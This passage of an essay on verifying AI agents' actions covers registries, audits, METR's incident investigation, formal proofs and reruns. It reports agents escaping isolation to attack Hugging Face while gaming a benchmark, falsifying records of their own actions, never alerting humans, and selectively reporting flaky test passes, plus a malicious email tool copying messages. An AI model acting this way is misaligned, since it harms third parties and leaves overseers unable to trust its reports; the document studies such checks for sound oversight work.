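*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on making agents' actions traceable. Existing audit logs often capture only isolated events, so the accompanying IETF architecture draft would link a user's intent to the delegation, authorisation and execution that followed. Attestation is optional in the draft. The IETF declined the request in July, according to the proposal's history, but held a session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November.

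That session was exploratory. The IETF's agenda for it excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. Such a session can help the IETF's leadership decide whether to form a group, but it cannot adopt a standard, so IETF 127 did not settle how to record an agent's actions.

### Registries that listed malicious tools

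ANS is too new to have much of a record, but registries of tools for agents have already failed. In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. The package was on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Its first 15 versions behaved normally, and version 1.0.16 added the line of code that did the copying. npm had correctly verified that the person publishing the update controlled the account that owned the package, but that check didn't cover what the new code did.

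A version-specific certificate would not have helped much. The publisher could have correctly registered version 1.0.16, the malicious one, and users would have had cryptographic proof that they were running 1.0.16. But the record would have made it easier to find out afterwards which users had that version.

ClawHub, a marketplace of add-on "skills" for the agent OpenClaw, had an even weaker check. When Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there in early 2026, a publisher needed little more than a GitHub account at least a week old. Koi found that 341 of the skills, about 12%, were malicious. Some systems require even less. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* warns that letting software register itself automatically may create entries with no accountable developer or organisation behind them.

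A domain check is stricter, but it depends on DNS. The attackers who hijacked three national domain registries in autumn 2026 could answer a certificate authority's queries about domains they did not own. They could presumably have passed an ANS registration authority's check the same way and obtained an agent identity under one of those domains. The Silver level adds little protection against this because its extra fingerprints are also in DNS. The real owner could discover the registration from its log entry, but only if they were monitoring the log.

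### When the operator keeps its own record

The operator knows its agents well, but it may have a reason to misreport them when its own conduct is in question. Suppose the coding agent's fix exposes customers' data. The operator may want its registry to show that it had already withdrawn the agent's permission, or that a contractor owned the agent. If it controls the only copy, it can change the entry before anyone asks. It also has a reason to leave a profitable agent listed as active after the first complaints.

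A customer or an independent service that holds checkpoints of the operator's log can expose a changed entry, but not one that was false from the start. The operator has less control over what is entered if a separate company handles registration. That company can refuse an agent if the domain check fails, and it has no stake in the coding agent's release. But it has a stake in registering agents if operators pay it to do so, as websites paid the certificate authorities. The same company may also manage the domain, run the registration authority and keep the log, in which case it could satisfy all three ANS levels largely on the basis of its own claims. Relying parties would do better if different organisations ran these parts, just as two checkers are more useful when they make different mistakes.

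If an operator must publish a signed, dated revocation record whenever it withdraws an agent, a bank can tell whether a payment came before or after the withdrawal, and the operator can't change the date afterwards. The record need not include the reason, which protects customers' data but leaves outsiders to guess whether the agent was dangerous or merely out of date. A lack of revocations doesn't show that an operator's agents are safe, because the operator may not revoke agents even when it should. To confirm the approvals and test results, the release manager still needs someone who witnessed them.

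## Can outside attesters and auditors do better?

An outsider could be the witness that the release manager still lacks, serving as an attester, an auditor or an investigator. An attester confirms one fact before the agent acts. An auditor inspects the operator from time to time, and an investigator works out what happened after something goes wrong. Only the attester can stop a particular bad deployment. Auditors and investigators usually arrive after the agent has acted, though expecting them may make the operator more careful.

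The company's own test server can serve as an attester for the release manager, though a customer would again want someone outside the company.

### The agent as a courier

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen proposes that the agent should carry the evidence but have no way to write it. The idea comes from the way institutions treat doctors. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning about a controlled drug, but the prescription requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source. For the coding agent, the process would run as follows:

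1. The agent tells the release gate that it wants to deploy to production. The gate replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to the test service, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each looks up its own fact and signs a statement containing that fact, the identifier, its own name and an expiry time.
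3. The agent brings the statements back. The gate checks each signature against a key registered beforehand and rejects any statement that has expired or has a different identifier. It also refuses the request if a statement is missing.
4. The gate applies a fixed policy to the facts. If they satisfy it, the gate deploys the build itself or gives the agent a permission that covers only this action. It then logs the decision with the evidence.

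The example policy in the paper amounts to this:

permit = (tests passed) and (coverage ≥ 80%) and (approvals ≥ 2) and (unresolved comments = 0) and (critical vulnerabilities = 0) and (high-severity vulnerabilities = 0)

Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. No model takes part in the decision, so the agent has nobody to persuade. Anyone with the log can apply the same rule to the same statements and get the same answer. If the agent claims two approvals but the review system has only one, the signed statement records only one and the gate blocks the agent.

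In the example, the test service's statement contains a passing result and 94.2% coverage, but neither the statement nor the random identifier identifies the build. Each statement should therefore include the build's hash, and the gate should check that all three hashes match the build it is about to deploy.

Even then, the gate can verify only that a service signed a statement, and someone who steals the test service's key can make any build look tested. Each of the three signatures covers a different fact, so none of them makes up for an error in another. If each service is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, there is about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) that at least one of the three statements is wrong. A second test service would reduce the risk of a false test result, but another scanner would not.

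A true statement can also become false before the agent acts. If the relevant fact changes once every T days on average, at random, the chance that it changes while a statement is valid for w days is:

P = 1 − e^(−w/T)

Suppose newly discovered vulnerabilities change the scanner's verdict about once every ten days. A statement valid for five minutes then has about a 0.03% chance of going out of date before it expires, and one valid for a day has about a 9.5% chance. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry or another check immediately before the action.

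An agent that reaches a harmful goal through permitted steps is much harder to deal with. One release might add a tool that exports customer records for a legitimate report, and a later release might let more programs use it. Each release could pass its tests and scans and get two approvals, but no rule in the policy covers their combined effect. Doctors can abuse their own safeguards in the same way, by writing a correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose. The design also leaves people to decide which actions need the gate and whether the policy is good enough. Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no trial of it, so nobody knows how often an agent or an attacker would get around it.

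### Paying the auditor differently

An auditor can check things the gate doesn't, such as whether the test service tests anything important and who holds its key. But several certificate authorities passed audits before they failed, and the authority normally pays for its own audit. Some of the best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were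 probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. Roughly half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

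The re-checks showed how unreliable audits were under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors put 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the re-checks put 59% above it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to comply but not so low that it looks suspicious. The re-checks found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Better firms joining the experiment therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

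Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate is less certain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. More honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

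The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them all together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, and if nobody re-checks the audits, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, since the pollution they reported jumped when the bonuses began. But the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source. A levy on all audited companies could provide one without letting any company reward a favourable verdict.

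Auditors could re-check a sample of an agent's justifications by rerunning the tests on the same build or asking the named approvers.

### How many justifications to re-check

Suppose an auditor re-checks each of an operator's justifications with probability s, chosen at random, and k of them are false. If a re-check always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

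If an auditor re-checks a random 5% of justifications (s = 5%) and 50 are false (k = 50), the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The total number of justifications affects the auditor's workload but not this chance. If re-checks expose only 80% of the false justifications they cover, the chance falls to 87%. If only ten are false, even perfect re-checks have a 40% chance of catching at least one.

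A 92% chance of catching at least one false justification is useful for judging the operator, but it gives customers little protection. On average, the auditor would catch only two or three of the 50. Someone who files a single false justification has a 95% chance of escaping detection. By Tirole's inequality, the penalty would have to be at least 20 times the gain to deter them if there is no reward for honesty. An auditor could instead re-check every large payment or irreversible action and sample the routine ones.

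The auditor also has to draw the sample without warning, after the agent has submitted its justification. Otherwise the operator can take extra care with the cases it knows the auditor will check. The sample has to come from a complete list, such as the record of a release gate that no deployment can bypass, and not from the harness's log.

### Who audits AI companies, and who pays

Most proposals for auditing AI concern the companies that develop the most capable models, not operators that deploy coding agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and more than 30 colleagues, 2026) describes the state of outside assessment at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. A few, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, had seen more, such as a model's written reasoning or internal documents. Assessments were usually done once,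 under confidential contracts, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, also founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, according to The Decoder. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and employees of leading AI companies. AIUC has an interest in audits because insurers can use them to set terms.

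Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the underlying accord, from September, doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter rules about who may audit, but the complaint is reasonable because a company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as the plants in Gujarat.

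Illinois has gone further by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and is the first state to do so according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement covers developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million and begins in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists further rules on auditors' access, record retention and publication of results.

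Two other states are considering who should be allowed to audit. California will keep a register of AI auditors and ban unregistered ones, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised lawmakers on some of these measures and supports them. A register can exclude incompetent auditors, but it may not make auditors report honestly, since the auditors in Gujarat were also certified.

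| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company |
| Illinois law | The AI company | The AI company |

Certification of agents themselves is also beginning. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves technical tests of agents and a retest every quarter. An operator that updates its coding agent weekly will make about a dozen changes between tests. An insurer has more reason than an ordinary auditor to judge agents accurately, because it loses money if it insures one that it wrongly judged safe. That incentive is weaker if the insurer also earns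 fees from certificates for agents it doesn't insure.

### When European law accepts self-assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, underwriting loans and deciding eligibility for social benefits. The provider examines its own quality-management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system complies. Fortune (2026) described the assessment as external and gave loans and social benefits as examples, but Article 43 doesn't require an outside assessor for either.

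Biometric systems are the main exception in that list. Their providers may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied recognised European standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, must assess them. AI in a product such as a medical device follows the assessment rules for that product, which often require a notified body.

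The assessment rules for high-risk systems, like the Act's logging rules, do not apply yet. Developers of general-purpose models follow different rules. Under the EU's code of practice for them, developers of models with "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune.

### Investigating after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published one of the first detailed outside accounts of such an incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

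Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI set the dates it would cover. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether it considered any of the removed information important.

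METR concluded that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. In all the transcripts, METR found at most six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and none where it did.

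All the agents' records came from OpenAI. METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, which included the agents' written reasoning. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

The investigators found a good way to test whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had first selected about 285 of them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the other record and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

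OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that METR could understand. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and matched six more to an agent in the set. This is like comparing a harness's log with a second writer's ledger. But both records came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not reveal activity missing from both.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. METR thought agents were unlikely to have altered the messages, but before OpenAI made its copy, some had gained administrative control of the system that stored them.

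Many transcripts were also far too long for anyone to read in full, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught the analysis agents missing data, inventing differences between datasets and describing misconduct too charitably. It found no sign that they had lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. An investigator that uses a model to read the evidence has the same difficulties with checkers that a release manager has.

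The agreed questions also left out much that a regulator or a court would want to know. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned fixes would work, and it did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI took enough care.

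### What outside checks cost

An operator could object to the expense of outside attesters and auditors. Each signed statement takes engineering work and adds a delay, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the courier design may not be worthwhile for routine actions. An operator can limit it to actions that are hard to reverse and have an auditor sample the rest. Honest audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice what plants had been paying, but the cheaper reports were so unreliable that the regulator barely used them. Small developers have a stronger objection, since a fee that OpenAI would hardly notice could keep them out of the market.

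Delay is less of a problem when an outsider confirms a single fact than when it conducts a whole investigation. A test service can report a finished run almost immediately. METR's work took four weeks from the agreement to publication, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The operator has to decide whether to suspend the agent long before then.

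A deadline can keep a check from delaying a release, but it may also make the check optional. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework for testing frontier models before release. Under the framework, government evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators ran out of time, so an understaffed evaluator would provide very little protection.

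Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, because a transcript may reveal customers' data, trade secrets or an unfixed flaw. METR dealt with this by working on OpenAI's premises, where it could read unredacted transcripts. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. Readers can't check the paraphrases, but they at least have the word of someone outside OpenAI who read the originals.

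A harder problem is that auditors may come to depend on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as cases where auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor of frontier AI companies would have only a handful of possible clients. Refusing payment helps, but METR still needs companies to give it access next time. METR says that worry about discouraging future invitations to investigators affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, since a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next investigation.

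Random assignment would also help, but it needs a large enough pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier model, assigning them at random changes little, and each will expect to audit the same company again. Brundage and colleagues think governments would struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Government assessors seem better for investigating those few companies, where independence is hardest to secure, but they would not be able to cover the thousands of operators that use the companies' models.

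Even the experts may lack good methods. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. This is a serious problem for anyone asked to certify that a model is safe in general. The coding agent's request is much easier to check, because confirming a test run or an approval takes no knowledge of machine learning.

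## Can a justification be checked without trusting whoever wrote it?

A test service or an auditor is one more party that the release manager has to trust, but some evidence can be checked without trusting its source. If somebody claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them and see that the claim is true. It doesn't matter who supplied the factors or how they found them, because wrong factors would give a different product.

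Mathematicians now apply this principle to arguments that nobody could check by hand. They write a claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic, which takes no ingenuity even when finding the proof took a great deal.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function, written ζ, equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The volunteers had established four things:

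1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

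The volunteers ran the checkers on an export because Lean source code can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one might interfere with the check. The export contains only the logical steps.

The writer of a Lean proof can also cheat by declaring its conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that its copy of Mathlib matches the official one byte for byte. One checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. The faster one needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, so a stranger with a powerful workstation can repeat the check.

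Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product was reporting on a proof that an Anthropic employee had released. That would seriously weaken most justifications, but it hardly matters here because Sutherland published the files, their hashes and the commands. Anyone with doubts can run a checker without Claude.

### The checker and the question

Readers of the proof still have to trust the checking programs. In Lean, a small component called the kernel approves every proof, and a bug in the kernel could let it accept a proof of something false. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in the Lean kernel and other checkers, as AI models became much better at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being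 told to.

Using several checkers helps because a false proof would have to get past all of them. A flaw in Lean's logic could still affect every checker, so Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Readers still have to trust set theory, the program that checked con-leche's proof, and the computer, but not Alpöge's honesty. Many other proofs depend on the same few things, so many people have reason to examine them.

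No checker can confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a valid proof of it that establishes less than readers think.

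The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to inspect. For any complex number s, whose real part is Re(s):

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 keeps an artificial value out of the claim. The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires a value there, so Mathlib supplies one. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 20 months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

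Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the most intricate ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. One paper's main result would settle a question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it proved the main result.

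### Proving things about software

Formal proofs can also cover programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

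The proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proofs as showing that each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing cannot establish this because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

But the proofs don't cover other programs, which may call the same libraries differently. The proofs also assume a model of one kind of chip, RISC-V, running Linux, while most servers use other chips. A library can return a wrong answer or reveal a password without crashing. If the coding agent's fix uses one of these libraries, the release manager has good evidence that certain crashes won't happen, but no evidence about whether the fix does its job.

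Richer properties need longer specifications, the formal descriptions of what a program should do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A reviewer has to trust or inspect only those 26,000 lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof. That is still a lot to read, and a mistake in them could undermine the proof without causing any check to fail.

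Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI can write the proofs. They discuss how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of Anthropic's own software into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. If one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can carry the same misunderstanding through all three, much as an agent can when it writes its own tests. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but the OpenAI papers support their point.

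### Running it again

Most justifications come without a formal proof, but somebody can often repeat the work. To check that the coding agent's tests pass, the company can rerun them on the same build, using a machine the agent can't reach. This takes about as much computation as the first run, and someone has to preserve the exact code, tools and inputs.

A rerun can also reveal selective reporting. Some faults make a test fail only part of the time. If a test fails with probability f on each run, an agent that runs it k times will see at least one pass with probability:

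P = 1 − f^k

If a run fails 80% of the time, an agent that tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to report. An independent rerun would still have an 80% chance of failing, even if the agent had left all its failed runs out of the log.

A rerun can also fail when the original report was accurate, for example because an outside service that the tests use has changed. Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated just to check them. A rerun that uses the same faulty tools may also repeat the same wrong result.

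Thompson's corrupted compiler copied its back door into every new compiler it built. If a suspicious engineer used it to rebuild everything from clean source code, the new build would match the old one exactly because both would contain the back door. The match would therefore seem to confirm that the old build was clean.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler, and write T(s) for the program that T produces from s:

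X = T(s), then Y = X(s)

X is a new version of the suspect compiler. Its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as s specifies. If A also behaves as s specifies, X and A should produce identical output from identical input. Compiling s with X should then give a program, Y, that matches A byte for byte, provided that A was itself built from s and compilation involves no randomness. If A contains a back door, Y will lack it and the two will differ.

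T only has to be free of tricks aimed at this particular compiler, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler used the method to confirm that a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, matched its source, and to expose a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. But a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. Explaining a harmless mismatch can also take considerable work.

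Proofs about machine code also avoid the problem, because they cover the instructions that the compiler produced. The proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal are of this kind. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, the instruction set that many servers use. The relying party has to trust a formal model of the processor instead of the compiler.

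### Tests the agent didn't write

Rerunning the coding agent's tests achieves little if the agent wrote weak ones. Dykstra therefore recommends judging a patch by things the agent neither wrote nor changed, such as an older set of tests, a formal property, or a static analyser (a program that looks for faults in code without running it). The agent also should not control the approval policy, the logging settings or the tests' expected results, because it could then change what counts as a pass while leaving every test in place.

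Passing these checks shows that the patch has not broken what the older tests cover and contains none of the faults the analyser can recognise. The checks take few resources to run, but people have to maintain them. A new feature often requires changes to old tests, which somebody other than the agent then has to approve.

Older tests usually miss faults in newer behaviour. Outside tests can also be wrong, as Sion and April found with their own test software. Static analysers have a more basic limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. An analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. A formal proof avoids this limit because the checker only has to follow an argument that the proof's author has already found.

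Good evidence can also go out of date. Dykstra suggests measuring how quickly a company notices. An auditor could update a component that the service depends on, then time how long the company's systems take to flag the conclusions that relied on the old version.

### When the checker can't see the data

Sometimes the relying party can't repeat a computation because the inputs are private. Suppose an agent calculates a drug dose from a patient's records. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* would let the agent run an approved program, identified by its hash, and submit evidence that this program produced the dose. The evidence could come from a special chip or be a cryptographic proof.

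With hardware attestation, the chip has a secret key from its manufacturer and keeps a protected area of memory. It computes a hash of the program loaded there and signs a report containing the hash. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. A match shows that a genuine chip loaded the right program. If the program also puts its answer in the report, the report shows that the answer came from that program. It doesn't show that the program is free of bugs or that the patient's recorded weight is right.

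The extra computation is usually modest, but the hospital has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, which researchers have broken repeatedly. In 2025, several academic teams with physical access to servers got past the memory protection of current chips, and some recovered keys that would let them forge reports. Manufacturers generally don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks like these. That is a serious gap when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator, or a data centre it pays, has physical access to the machine.

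A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The party that ran the program produces a short proof that the program gave this result, without revealing the private inputs. It may seem impossible to check a long computation without repeating it, but a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how randomness can help. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether:

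A(Br) = Cr

A wrong C fails this test at least half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, its chance of passing every round is less than one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 10¹² steps, while 20 rounds take about 6 × 10⁹, or roughly 170 times fewer. The checker has to choose r after seeing C. If the other party knew r beforehand, it could prepare a wrong C that passes, just as an operator could prepare for an audit if it knew the sample in advance.

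Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate random checks and hide the inputs. Checking one can take a fraction of a second, but producing it often takes thousands of times as much computation as running the program. That much computation may be acceptable for a dose calculation, but a proof would be a poor way to check the coding agent's tests, which the company can rerun.

These proofs can fail because of mistakes in their design or implementation. In 2018, a cryptographer working on the digital currency Zcash found an error in the published method behind its proofs. The error would have let someone create counterfeit coins unnoticed, and experts had overlooked it for years. The developers fixed it and found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but the proofs' privacy made it hard to be certain.

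### What the coding agent's request leaves open

| Claim | How somebody can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Rerun them on the same build | Whether they test what matters |
| Two people approved | Look up both approvals in the review system | Whether they understood the change |
| The scan found no serious vulnerability | Rerun the scanner with the same settings | Flaws that the scanner can't recognise |
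| The change is worth the risk | No such check exists | Whether to deploy |

Unlike the test results, Monday's approvals can't be reproduced, so the release manager has to trust the review system's record or ask the two people who gave them. The manager can check the other two facts using only a machine and tools they trust.

Whether the change is worth the risk depends partly on estimates that no program can verify. Suppose the flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 loss next week, so fixing it now saves $10,000 on average. If the deployment has a 1% chance of causing a $300,000 outage, its expected cost is $3,000 and the company should go ahead, but at 5% the cost is $15,000 and the company should wait. A program can confirm the arithmetic, but not whether 1% or 5% is closer to the truth. Past deployments may help with the estimate, though somebody has to judge whether this one resembles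 them. People may also disagree about how much an hour without the service matters to customers.

The share of ordinary agent actions that people could check without trusting the agent is uncertain, because the available figures are indirect. Mathematics should be the easiest case, yet only about 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. About 13% of the theorems with code lacked a formal statement of the main result, so perhaps 40% of the papers had one. The gaps reflect unfinished work more than any limit in principle, and OpenAI or others may fill many of them.

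Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims from everyday coding that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, which give a rough idea of how many such claims can be checked. About a fifth were misreported observations or misattributed evidence, which a lookup or a rerun could usually settle. Most of the others overstated success. Some of those would also be easy to check, such as an agent's claim that it had finished when its changes had gone to the wrong repository, but others concerned conditions that nobody had thought to test. The checkable share is therefore probably well above a fifth, at least for coding mistakes that users notice.

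Counting whole actions may be misleading, because most contain both kinds of claim. When an agent pays an invoice, software can match the amount and account number against the order, but somebody has to decide whether the work was good enough to pay for. When an agent prescribes a drug, a pharmacist can recalculate the dose in seconds, but the choice of drug may depend on how much pain the patient will accept to avoid a side effect.
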